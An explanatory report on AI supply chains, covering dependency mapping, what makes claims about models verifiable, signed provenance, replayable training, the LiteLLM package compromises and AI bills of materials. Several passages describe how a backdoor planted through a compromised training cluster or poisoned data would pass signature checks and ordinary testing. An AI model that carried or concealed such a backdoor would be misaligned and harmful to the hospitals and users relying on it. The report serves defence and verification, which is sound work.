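# Verifiability, Governability and Resilience in AI Supply Chains: What They Mean and How to Measure Them

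## What an AI supply chain is and who depends on whom

An AI supply chain consists of the organisations, data, models, software, hardware and services that produce and run an AI system. Few organisations that use AI build the whole system themselves. A bank or a hospital more often takes a model that someone else trained, has another company adapt it, and runs it on rented computers. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) distinguishes AI supply chains from "AI in supply chains", the use of AI to improve ordinary supply chain processes.

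*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the supply chain as a network of organisations. One organisation is upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and the organisation that receives those inputs is downstream. A company can be both upstream and downstream of another. For example, a cloud provider may rent computers to a model developer and then sell that developer's model to its own customers. Some paths also form loops, as when records of how people use a product go back to the developer as training data, and no organisation in such a loop is clearly upstream.

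### Artifacts, transformations and infrastructure

Three terms from *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describe the parts of this network. Artifacts are stored objects such as datasets, model files and container images (packages that bundle a program with the other software it needs). Transformations are the software processes that turn existing artifacts into new ones. Infrastructure is the computers, storage and operating environments that transformations run on. An organisation can own its infrastructure or rent it. Renting saves the organisation work but makes it dependent on the owner.

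The most important artifact is the file of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how a model turns an input into an output. During training, a program feeds the model a very large set of examples and adjusts the weights a little at each step to bring the model's outputs closer to the desired outputs. Training a large model from scratch is so expensive that only a few organisations do it, and most others start from existing weights.

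Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. A developer who fine-tunes a model can change all its weights, or leave them alone and train a small set of extra weights called an adapter. An adapter works reliably only with the exact version of the model it was trained with. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. The model needs less memory and runs faster, but it can lose accuracy, particularly on tasks that need exact numerical reasoning.

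Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. A hospital that downloads a model's weights keeps that copy whatever the developer does later, so it controls which version it uses. If it uses a hosted model instead, the provider controls the version and can replace the weights without changing the product's name.

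Weights are also harder to examine than ordinary software. An engineer can read a training script or a configuration file and work out what it will do, but nobody can do this reliably with a list of several billion numbers. An outsider cannot check the weights by repeating the training either, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out.

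People can easily check whether two files are the same by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files give identical hashes, and changing even one character of a file gives a different hash. A publisher can also use a secret key to create a digital signature for a file, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. Neither tool shows how a model's weights were produced, and a publisher can sign a defective model in good faith.

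### An example: a hospital's discharge letters

A hypothetical hospital group uses an AI assistant to draft discharge letters, the summaries that patients and their family doctors receive after a hospital stay. One lab trained the underlying model and released its weights. An unrelated publisher quantized the weights to make the model smaller and put that version on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. A software vendor downloaded it, fine-tuned it on old discharge letters and sold the result to the hospital group, which runs it on a rented cloud. A second lab's hosted model checks each draft for errors before a doctor reads it.

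The hospital group has contracts with the vendor, the cloud company and the second lab. It has no contract with the lab that trained the drafting model or the publisher that compressed it, although both shaped every letter the assistant writes.

Real AI supply chains can involve this many parties. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 derivatives of a single IBM language model, many of them made by outside developers. Of the eighteen derived directly from it, five are fine-tuned and thirteen are quantized. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads on Hugging Face are of models that developers have altered at least twice, as the publisher and the vendor did here. Downloads are a poor guide to how many hospitals or banks depend on such models, but they show that repeated alteration is not rare.

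Of the parties in the example, the unrelated publisher is the least familiar and perhaps the most typical. In *EvoCache*, Wang and Buyya (2026) audited the 1,000 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common file format for quantized models. Of the 100 most popular models, 61 were available from at least two independent publishers. They then grouped versions of the same model that different publishers had quantized with the same settings. In 724 of 738 groups (98.1%), the publishers had no identical files.

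Much of this difference between files comes from innocent choices. In the pairs that differed most, the publishers had used different sample texts to decide how to round the weights, or only one had used a sample text. Where Wang and Buyya could line up the weights, typically only about 6% of the bits differed. The hash of the hospital's compressed model will not match that of the original lab's file, and probably won't match that of any other publisher's file. The mismatch is therefore not a sign of tampering, and comparing hashes with other publishers' files cannot rule tampering out.

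### The software underneath

A model's weights can't be used until software loads them, and that software has its own suppliers. To count these suppliers, Cesarano and Monperrus listed the jobs that an AI system needs done, from collecting data through training to answering requests, and added the shared tools that every stage uses. They then used a language model to help list candidate open-source projects for each job, and kept only the 48 that a primary source confirmed were used in real products.

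Those projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which are the software packages they list as required. These packages require further packages, and tracing all of them gave 11,508. The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages behind them another 309 million, about 392 million in total. An operator who chooses these projects therefore also takes on nearly four times as much code from packages they did not choose.

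No hospital runs all 48 projects, so the total for the complete stack overstates a typical customer's exposure. In other respects the total is too low. For C and C++ projects, Cesarano and Monperrus counted only direct dependencies, and their method misses software that package managers do not list, such as graphics chip drivers. They also left out everything that is not software.

The distribution of the code may matter more than its quantity. Of the 82.6 million lines, 51 million belong to the shared tools that build, package and monitor software at every stage, so a fault in one tool can affect data collection, training and live service at once. LiteLLM, for example, is a library that connects applications to many models. Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency in its build system to publish a release that stole cloud passwords and keys from the machines that installed it.

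### Who depends on whom

No one keeps a list of which companies depend on which, as package managers do for software, so Cen and colleagues had to reconstruct one from public documents. Their program searched Google month by month, from November 2022 onwards, for news of deals and partnerships involving 36 large model providers. A language model then extracted the relationships described in each document. This process identified about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 documents.

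The best-connected tenth of companies hold about 80% of the established ties between companies. The share is higher for chips and computing (about 86%) and lower for data (about 71%). Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most connections. Cen and colleagues got a different order when they scored organisations by how far upstream they are as suppliers. Chip and infrastructure companies such as TSMC, Groq and Broadcom ranked at the top, and buyers such as US federal agencies and Uber ranked near the bottom.

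The number of recorded ties is a rough indicator of dependence, meaning a measured quantity that stands for a property nobody can measure directly. A partnership that exists mainly in a press release can count as much as a chip contract that a company needs to survive. The search also favours the companies it started from. All fifteen of the best-connected organisations were among the 36 names that Cen and colleagues put into the search, so their prominence is weak evidence. The position of the chip suppliers is better supported, because none of the six organisations with the highest upstream scores was on the starting list. Errors in reading the documents seem to be a smaller problem. Cen and colleagues checked 50 relationships by hand. They confirmed 45 in full, could no longer check the sources for four, and found a wrong status in one.

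One entry in the dataset records that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business, so its contract with one supplier made it dependent on two. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes nearly all AI deployments as dependent on large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for computing, storage and networks. The hospital's drafting model and the hosted model that checks it come from different labs, but both may still run in the same company's data centres.

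### Where the chain ends

People disagree about how far back the hospital should look. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, divides the chain into five layers: hardware, computing infrastructure, an "AI core" of data, algorithms and models, deployment, and the interfaces through which people use the system. It also identifies "grey zones", such as outsourced data labelling and staff use of unapproved AI tools, where control is unclear or split between parties.

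Liu and Turobov (2026), at Cambridge, use a far larger map in *AI supply chain country report*, with 14 layers and 137 elements. An element is any distinct input, capability, service or enabling condition that AI systems need, such as helium, chip design or public subsidy. In 117 policy documents, mostly from governments, a third of the elements never appear, while four (subsidies, standards bodies, rules on hosting data, and specialised or national datasets) account for roughly a third of all references.

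In *Supply chain*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, Brackett (2026) treats the lack of a settled definition of the AI supply chain as a practical obstacle. Governments cannot set priorities if the definition is too broad, and a definition that is too narrow leaves them unprepared for the risks it excludes. Brackett recommends that the US government build agreement on a definition and state which components each of its AI initiatives covers.

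The second half of that advice looks more achievable than the first. The Oxford taxonomy is meant to help organisations find security risks, while the Cambridge map is meant to show governments what they have and lack. A security team has little reason to track helium. But anyone who measures a supply chain has to say where it stops. The meaning of a claim that a company has checked 90% of its chain depends on whether the chain has five layers or 137 elements.

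Many organisations could not make such a claim under any definition. In a survey for the Oxford taxonomy, 78% of participants reported limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations took part, so the figure represents about 14 people and is weak evidence about industry at large. The result is still discouraging, because the group included specialists in security, finance and defence.

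Visibility is only part of what a buyer needs. In *The Architecture of Trust*, an essay on technology policy among democratic allies, Kucik and Botting (2026) argue that countries want to be confident that critical systems stay "governable, observable, and resilient" even when they rely on foreign suppliers. The essay describes each idea in one line but doesn't explain how to measure it. No standard appears to define the three together, and engineers, regulators and emergency planners have mostly worked on them separately.

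The hospital group's assistant raises questions of verifiability, governability and resilience. Verifiability concerns whether the group can check what its suppliers claim about the model. Governability concerns whether anyone with the authority to change or stop the assistant can actually do so. Resilience concerns what the wards do when part of the assistant is unavailable.

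## What it means for a claim about an AI system to be verifiable

Suppose the software vendor tells the hospital group that it built the drafting model from one lab's published weights and removed patients' names from the discharge letters before training on them. Verifiability is the degree to which someone other than the vendor can establish whether each claim is true, using known resources and stated trust assumptions. It is a property of a claim in a particular setting, not of a model as a whole, because the hospital may be able to check one of the vendor's claims in a minute while nobody outside the company can check another.

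### The six parts of the definition

Anyone who calls a claim verifiable should be able to name six things:

- The claim is a statement precise enough to turn out false.
- The claimant is whoever makes it, here the vendor.
- The verifier is whoever checks it, such as the hospital group or a regulator.
- The evidence is what the verifier examines, for example the vendor's training logs.
- The trust anchor is the party, key or device that the verifier must take on trust for the rest of the evidence to count. If the vendor signed the logs, the trust anchor is its signing key and the staff who control it.
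- The cost and error rate are what the check takes and how often it gives the wrong answer.

No standard sets out these six parts together, and the literatures behind them use the word "verifiable" differently. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) defines verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. A promise to follow a written data protocol fits this definition, but a promise to act in society's interests is too vague.

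Cesarano and Monperrus apply a stricter definition to a narrower subject. Anyone who takes in an AI artifact must be able to establish independently that it is what its producer claims, and to detect tampering without trusting the producer or whoever stored and delivered the file. Brundage and colleagues cover promises and conduct as well as files, and they accept degrees of certainty. They also count an outside auditor's work as support for a claim, so the verifier may end up trusting the auditor. An audit that had to rely on the vendor's own logs would therefore make the vendor's claim more verifiable under Brundage and colleagues' definition, but would not satisfy Cesarano and Monperrus.

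The six-part definition keeps the broad subject and the degrees, and it requires the verifier to say who or what is being trusted. *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems* (2026) treats the trust anchor as a set of propositions that the verifier has decided to assume true, and starts the reasoning from these rather than from the issuer of a credential. Two verifiers can therefore reach different conclusions from the same logs. For example, the hospital group may accept the vendor's key while a regulator investigating the vendor does not.

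The effort needed to check a claim matters because many parties have to repeat it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), which is about checking scientific work, points out that an author structures an argument once, but every reader who checks it has to work through it again. A vendor with 200 hospital customers creates the same problem if each customer has to examine the logs separately. A check can also pass a false claim or reject a true one. For example, comparing hashes between publishers of compressed models would reject many legitimate files.

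### Transparency, traceability, reproducibility and safety

A developer is transparent if it makes information about its systems and operations available, though that information may be false. If the vendor publishes a list of its training data, the hospital has something to check but does not yet know whether the list is complete.

Cesarano and Monperrus define traceability as the ability to list and verify everything an artifact descends from and everything that descends from it. Developers had trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images, before the Stanford Internet Observatory confirmed in December 2023 that the dataset contained more than 1,000 items of child sexual abuse material. The Observatory recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software connected the dataset to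 those models, so investigators could verify a claim about the dataset without being able to list its descendants.

A result is reproducible if someone else can produce it again. Reproducing a result is a powerful way to check how it came about, but verification does not always require it. The hospital can confirm that it has the right file without recreating it. Reproduction is also not always enough, because anyone who repeats a badly designed test will get the same misleading score.

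A verified system can also be harmful. A lab might prove that it trained a model on exactly the data it published, but the model might have learned incorrect drug doses from that data. Brundage and colleagues warn that people harmed by a false claim may lack the power to force a correction, even when a check exposes the claim.

### Four kinds of claim

How a verifier can check a claim depends mainly on what the claim is about.

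| Subject of the claim | Example | Possible check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of a file | "This is the file the lab released" | Compare its hash with the lab's | The verifier needs a reliable copy of the lab's hash |
| Process that made it | "We removed patients' names before training" | Repeat the process, or rely on a signed record | Ordinary training does not repeat exactly |
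| Computation that was run | "Our largest model checked this letter" | Run the same request again | Results vary with the hardware, and customers of a hosted model do not have its weights |
| Behaviour in use | "Fewer than one letter in 1,000 gives a wrong dose" | Test the system and monitor it | Tests cover only some of the possible inputs |

The easiest claims to check are often the least useful to a hospital. For example, a matching hash is no evidence that the letters doctors care about are accurate. Brundage and colleagues describe the same tension between verifiability and generality, in that a score on one safety measure is easier to verify than safety as a whole.

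Claims about computation are harder to verify than they look. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the same weights, prompt and software can produce different text on different GPUs (the graphics chips that run most large models), even when the model always picks its most probable next word. An auditor who reran the hospital's request and got a different answer would therefore not have shown that the second lab had substituted a cheaper model.

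Engineers can remove much of this variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of one model but reduced throughput, the work the machines complete per second, by about 61.5%. Another team later cut the loss to about 34%. A provider would have to accept that loss on every request it wanted outsiders to be able to check this way.

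### Why tests can refute "never" but not prove it

Testing cannot prove that the assistant never invents a medication, however many correct letters it produces, because testers can try only some of the inputs it could receive. A single invented medication would disprove the claim.

Correct letters are still evidence, but they provide less reassurance about rare failures than most people expect. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) states that if a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and the tester knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is about 50%. One way to derive this rule is to assume that the failure rate is constant and that every rate is equally likely before the test. After *n* hours without failure, the probability of *t* more is then *n*/(*n* + *t*), which is one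 half when *t* equals *n*. Similarly, a hospital that has seen 10,000 letters without a dangerous error has roughly even odds of finding at least one in the next 10,000.

The target for passenger aircraft is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Manufacturers avoid such long tests by also examining the design. If that examination leaves engineers 95% confident that a system has no faults, *n* hours without failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can gain this confidence by examining a trained model, because its internal workings are too opaque.

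The calculation also assumes that future inputs will resemble the tested ones. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, breaks that assumption. If an attacker chooses a trigger that ordinary discharge letters never contain, 10,000 clean letters are almost no evidence that the backdoor is absent.

Treaty inspectors face a similar asymmetry. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but will struggle to prove it lacks one. The paper's partial remedy is for inspectors to account for as much of the state's finite computing power as they can, so that less remains for secret work. This helps with claims about what a developer did with its chips, but not with claims about everything a model might write, because nobody can test every possible prompt.

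### Why ordinary training does not repeat exactly

An outsider can often check conventional software for tampering by compiling the same source code in the same environment and comparing the hash of the result with that of the distributed program. Engineers call this a reproducible build.

Training a model usually cannot be checked this way, because computers round as they add, and the total can therefore depend on the order of addition. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units and may combine their results in a different order each time. The tiny differences feed into the next adjustment of the weights and compound over millions of steps.

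Lower-precision number formats make the problem worse. When Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, spread one model across four GPUs instead of two, the number of next-word predictions that changed was 18 times higher with a four-bit format than with a common 16-bit one.

A developer can get identical results from repeated runs on the same machines. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) call this determinism and reserve "reproducibility" for identical results on different hardware. According to *DASH* (2026), deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry, although it can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. Cesarano and Monperrus's finding that two runs on the same machines give different weights therefore reflects common practice rather than a technical limit. Even with determinism, an outsider using different chips will get weights that do not match the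 developer's.

### The argument from signed records

If outsiders cannot repeat the training, they can ask for a record of it. A provenance record states where an artifact came from and which steps and inputs produced it. Signing the record turns it into an attestation, a statement that others can check for origin and alteration. The vendor might then argue that every artifact in the assistant has a signed provenance record, so the system is verifiable. To reassure the hospital, this argument needs three premises:

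1. The signer was honest, and no attacker controlled the signer's systems.
2. The record settles the claim at issue.
3. Someone checks the record.

Cesarano and Monperrus describe a counterexample to this argument. An attacker takes over a lab's training cluster, the linked computers on which it trains models, and uses it to put a backdoor into a model. The cluster still issues its usual record with a valid signature, so the hospital's signature check would pass. If the hospital paid for a second training run on clean machines, the new weights would differ from the lab's whether or not the lab's cluster had been compromised, so the mismatch would not be evidence either way.

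The premise about the signer is false here, and the hospital cannot find that out from the record. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that signed records change whom or what the verifier has to trust. The verifier can test the artifact itself if the build is reproducible, but for a trained model it has to trust the attester, the party that signed the statement, and every machine the attester relied on. The LiteLLM attack showed this weakness in ordinary software. The malicious release had valid signatures because the project's legitimate build system had produced it.

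Even when its signer is honest, a record supports a claim only if it concerns that claim. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), on checking research produced by AI, distinguishes what an author claims from what a checking tool examines. The tool can be right about what it examined while the author's claim remains untested. In one project that translated 26 textbooks into a language for machine-checked proofs, many of the translated statements were wrong, and a valid proof of a wrong translation does not support the textbook. Similarly, a record that truthfully names the lab's dataset and training code would support a claim about the model's origin, but it would not show the hospital whether the letters give the right doses.

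A claim can be verifiable even if nobody verifies it, but the hospital wants reassurance, and that requires someone to check. Brundage and colleagues caution that customers may never demand the checks available to them. Checking the signature would not have helped with the compromised cluster, though it would have detected a cruder attack in which someone swapped the file after the lab had signed it.

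The signed record supports a narrower conclusion than the vendor's, namely that whoever held the key made certain statements about a certain file and that nobody has altered the file since. Investigators then know whom to question, which is useful but far from enough to make the system verifiable.

### Recomputing as much as possible

Cesarano and Monperrus propose to reduce what the attester has to vouch for. Some steps in the chain, such as preparing data, converting file formats and quantizing weights, can give the same output every time, so an outsider can repeat them and compare hashes. Only the training would then depend on an attestation.

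In the hospital's chain, this would make the unrelated publisher's work much easier to check. If the publisher recorded its software, settings and sample text, anyone could compress the lab's weights again and see whether the result matched the published file. People would still have to rely on signed statements for the lab's original training and the vendor's fine-tuning. The proposal leaves fewer places to hide tampering, but it does not address the compromised cluster, because that attack happens during training.

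Two projects from late 2026 go further by making training itself repeatable. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights using software that performs every sum in a fixed order on any supported chip and reads the training data in a fixed sequence. They published the data, a copy of the model from every 100th step, and a hash for each step. An auditor can replay one step on a single ordinary computer and compare the result with the published hash. One such computer could not replay the whole run, so many auditors have to divide the steps between them.

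Training this way was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than well-optimised ordinary training, depending on the number of machines. Partly for that reason, Gensyn used about a tenth as much data as the developers of a comparable open model, and its model scored lower on benchmarks.

Rhyner and colleagues found a method with less overhead, which is to avoid the rounding. If every partial sum fits exactly into the number format, the order of addition does not affect the result. Their software checks whether the sums fit and, when it cannot confirm that they do, recomputes the result exactly. An eight-billion-weight model went through identical states on AMD and NVIDIA chips. For three models of eight to 14 billion weights, the method added 11.8% to 60.5% to the time per step on larger inputs. Those figures and Gensyn's have different baselines, and the runs lasted only 200 steps, so they do not yet show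 the overhead for a full training run. But the two projects undercut Cesarano and Monperrus's view that nobody can check training by comparing outputs.

Exact replay would expose the attacker in the compromised cluster, because a step that included secret training examples would not match its published hash. But auditors would detect the mismatch only if they replayed that step. If they replayed a random 90% of the steps and the attacker had altered only one, they would miss it one time in ten. Replay also requires some trust, since most people would rely on auditors' reports, and the auditors would use a proprietary Gensyn library.

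Replay cannot detect poisoned examples already in the published data, because the honest run and the replay would both include them. Cesarano and Monperrus cite research that put the cost of poisoning a web-scale dataset at only $60. Replay also requires access to the data. The vendor fine-tuned its model on confidential discharge letters, so unless it can let an auditor use them, the hospital will have to rely on a signed statement for that step.

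## Provenance records: signatures, bills of materials and lineage

The hospital group has to rely on someone's record of each supply-chain step it cannot repeat. These records range from a signature on one file to an inventory of every model, dataset and software package in the assistant. Even a genuine record may not show what the hospital group needs to know, so the group has to understand exactly what each kind establishes.

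### Signing a model release

Developers usually distribute a large model as a folder, with the weights split across several files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature format for such folders from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. If the lab that trained the hospital's drafting model used this format with a public log, a release would involve five steps:

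1. The lab's software calculates a hash of every file in the folder.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest. Changing any file would change its hash, and changing the manifest to match would invalidate the signature.
4. It enters the signature in a public append-only log, where anyone can add an entry but nobody can alter an old one unnoticed.
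5. The hospital downloads the folder, checks the signature and the log entry, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

If the lab signs with a stored key, a thief who copies the key can sign as the lab until someone notices. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids the stored key. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the lab's training system first proves its identity through a login provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links this identity to the signature and stays valid just long enough to sign one model. The hospital can still verify the signature years later because the log entry shows that the lab signed before the certificate expired.

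The hospital can confirm that the entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. The log's software combines the hashes of entries in pairs, then combines the results the same way until one hash remains. To check that an entry contributed to that final hash, the hospital needs one neighbouring hash from each level. A log with a billion entries has about 30 levels, so the proof is about 30 hashes long.

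The log also makes it harder for a rogue employee to release a model in the lab's name, since the signature would leave a public entry. But the lab has to watch for such entries, and Sigstore's *Threat Model* treats this monitoring as critical. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the certificate authority accepts a valid login as sufficient proof of identity, so an attacker who takes over the lab's account could obtain a genuine certificate. The hospital's trust anchors are the login provider, Sigstore's certificate authority and log, and everyone who controls the lab's account.

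A valid signature identifies the signer but does not show that the signer trained the model. Anyone can copy a model, add a backdoor and sign the result under their own name, so Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the reference software for the format, requires the person checking a Sigstore signature to specify the identity they expect.

OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature when someone uploads it to a sharing site, deploys it or builds another model from it, but deployers often skip the check. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run services across groups of machines. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but systems that run models on Kubernetes typically download the weights at startup and use them unverified. Speed is a weak reason to skip the check, because Kliukovkin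 found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, although hashing it in a separate pass afterwards adds up to 53%.

### What build records add

SLSA's *Software attestations* describes a bare signature as a single bit of information, whose meaning the signer and the verifier must agree on separately. Depending on the lab, a signature might mean "we released this file" or "this file passed our tests".

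The open in-toto format makes a signature's meaning explicit. An in-toto statement identifies its subject by hash, gives the type of claim, and sets out the claim itself. The OpenSSF format already wraps its manifest in an in-toto statement, but version 1.1.1 of the signing software leaves support for further claims to future work. A lab that signs a model with this version identifies the model's files without describing how it trained the model.

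*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a list of training claims to fill that gap, including the versions of the datasets, the training code, the software environment, the random seeds and the type of chip. Each claim would be attached to the hash of the resulting model, so the vendor could not pass off one model's record as another's. A check in the hospital's systems would then admit, quarantine or block the model. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the design.

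SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard such a record is to forge. At build level 1, the producer supplies a record of how it built the software. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents the build steps from accessing the signing key. Even level 3 does not stop an attacker who secretly inserts malicious code into the build or who controls the build service, as with the compromised training cluster.

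### The LiteLLM attacks

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the library that connects applications to many models, twice in 2026. Signatures played a different part each time.

In the first attack, attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran as part of their build process. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), this exposed a token, a kind of password for software, that allowed uploads to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. On 24 March the attackers published LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports initial evidence that they uploaded the packages directly, bypassing the official build process. The developers found no malicious code in the main branch of their source repository.

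StepSecurity (2026), a security company, analyzed both versions. Version 1.82.8 contained a file that ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program didn't use LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, login keys and the contents of configuration files, encrypted them and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. On a Kubernetes cluster, it also tried to install a backdoor on every machine. Some victims had never chosen LiteLLM but got it through browser-use, a tool that lets AI agents operate websites. Its developers had set their installer to accept any recent version of LiteLLM, and it fetched the malicious one.

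LiteLLM's developers say the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, but PyPI's staff measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counted more than 119,000 downloads. The longer figure fits the download count better. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would give only 68,000 installations across all versions in 40 minutes.

The March releases probably carried no attestations. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, PyPI's replacement for long-lived upload tokens, only after the attack. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that PyPI's official publishing workflow creates attestations by default for projects that use Trusted Publishers. LiteLLM's developers also began signing their container images only with a later version. StepSecurity found the malicious file listed in the package's internal manifest with a correct hash,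 but this doesn't show that the file was legitimate, because whoever assembles a package writes its manifest. If LiteLLM had already been publishing attestations, their absence from the March releases could have warned users.

The second attack would have passed such a check. LiteLLM reports that on 21 October the project's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0, which contained malware that stole credentials. Unlike the March releases, this one had the legitimate build system's signature. The developers replaced their signing key two days later and in November moved to signing without a stored key, so there is no longer a key that thieves could copy and use later. This change would not stop an attacker who controls the pipeline, because the pipeline could still request a certificate in its own name.

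Simpler habits offer some protection against both kinds of attack. PyPI advises developers to keep a lock file, a list of exact package versions and their hashes, so that an installer cannot automatically fetch a new release. Such pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official container image in March. PyPI also suggests waiting perhaps three days before installing any new release, except for urgent security fixes. PyPI quarantined the March packages within hours, so a three-day wait would have been more than long enough to avoid them.

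### A bill of materials for the hospital's assistant

When news of the October attack broke, the hospital group would have needed to know at once whether its assistant contained version 1.107.0. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and services in an AI system. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) suggests fields for one. The table below uses some of those fields, with invented version details, and assumes that the vendor uses LiteLLM to reach the second lab's model.

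| Component | Supplier | Derived from | Version and integrity reference | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting model | Software vendor | Compressed model and discharge letters | 2.3, hash | Fine-tuning cannot be repeated by outsiders |
| Compressed model | Unrelated publisher | First lab's model | May 2026, hash | Sample text used for rounding |
| Original model | First lab | Trained from scratch | 1.0, hash and signature | Training data |
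| Discharge letters | Software vendor | Hospital records | March 2026 copy, hash | How the vendor removed names |
| Checking model | Second lab | Unknown | Product name only | Weights, lineage and training data |
| LiteLLM | PyPI | LiteLLM project | 1.83.0, hash | None known |

A real AIBOM would be much longer. Friedman and Leiserson insist that it include a full software bill of materials, the equivalent list for ordinary programs, in which LiteLLM would be one entry among many.

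The last column may be the most informative. Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so these fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. They want suppliers to record each gap as a "known unknown" instead of dropping the field. The hospital could then tell whether a supplier doesn't know where its data came from or never considered the question.

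An AIBOM is still the supplier's own account. The hospital can use the hashes to confirm that it has the listed files, but it cannot tell from the list whether the vendor left anything out. If the contract required an accurate list, the hospital can still treat a false or incomplete one as a breach. An AIBOM also describes what a system consists of, not how it behaves. The checking model's row will look the same even if the second lab changes the weights behind its product name.

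### Formats and the missing minimum

Software tools exchange these lists in two main formats, CycloneDX from the OWASP Foundation, a non-profit for software security, and SPDX from the Linux Foundation. Both began with ordinary software and have since added fields for AI. CycloneDX treats a model as a component with an optional model card, which summarises its purpose, training and test results. SPDX has separate sets of fields for models and datasets, and connects them through named relationships such as "trained on". Both formats give vendors a standard way to record their training data but do not require them to disclose it.

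In 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*, a list of 48 fields, but the document states that these "minimum elements are not mandatory". Friedman and Leiserson argue that a list of options cannot set a minimum, because one vendor could fill in three fields, a competitor forty, and both could claim to have followed it. They contrast it with the minimum elements that the US government published for ordinary software in 2021, which established a baseline that toolmakers and regulators then used.

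They also object that some of the G7 fields are too open-ended. Two vendors asked to list their "security controls" could give answers that no program can compare. They also think the G7 agencies consulted too few of the companies that would have to produce the lists.

Friedman and Leiserson want governments to work on the supply of AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) and the demand for them at the same time. On the supply side, developers, customers, researchers and officials would agree on a truly minimal set of fields for an AIBOM. The memo offers 21 fields as a starting point and includes model legislation that would give an official 540 days to finish the document defining that minimum. On the demand side, buyers and regulators would immediately require vendors to keep an internal inventory and answer questions about it, but not yet to hand over an AIBOM. The payment card industry already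 has a similar rule for software that handles card data.

They argue that either half could work alone but would carry risks. Negotiations could drag on as an academic exercise if no customer is waiting for the result. If the inventory stays inside the company, customers have to take the vendor's word that it exists. But demanding a full AIBOM before anyone agrees on its contents would force vendors to prepare a different document for each customer.

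The criticism of the G7 list is persuasive, although the memo does not set a minimum either. In its model law, Friedman and Leiserson only ask officials to "consider" the 21 fields, because they do not want to fix technical details in statute. The demand-side rule looks more useful to the hospital in the short term. A vendor that has to answer questions about its components can say within hours whether it shipped a compromised package, whatever format its component list is in.

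### Models with several parents

The hospital's drafting model has a simple lineage, from the lab's weights to the compressed version to the vendor's version. Many models have a more complicated one. For example, a developer can merge two models of the same design by averaging their weights, perhaps taking 70% of each number from one and 30% from the other. The merged model has two parents and may inherit faults from both.

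Distillation links one model to another through training data. A developer has a large "teacher" model answer many questions and trains a smaller "student" on the answers. The student contains none of the teacher's weights. It often starts from the weights of a third model, in which case it descends from that model through its weights and from the teacher through its training data.

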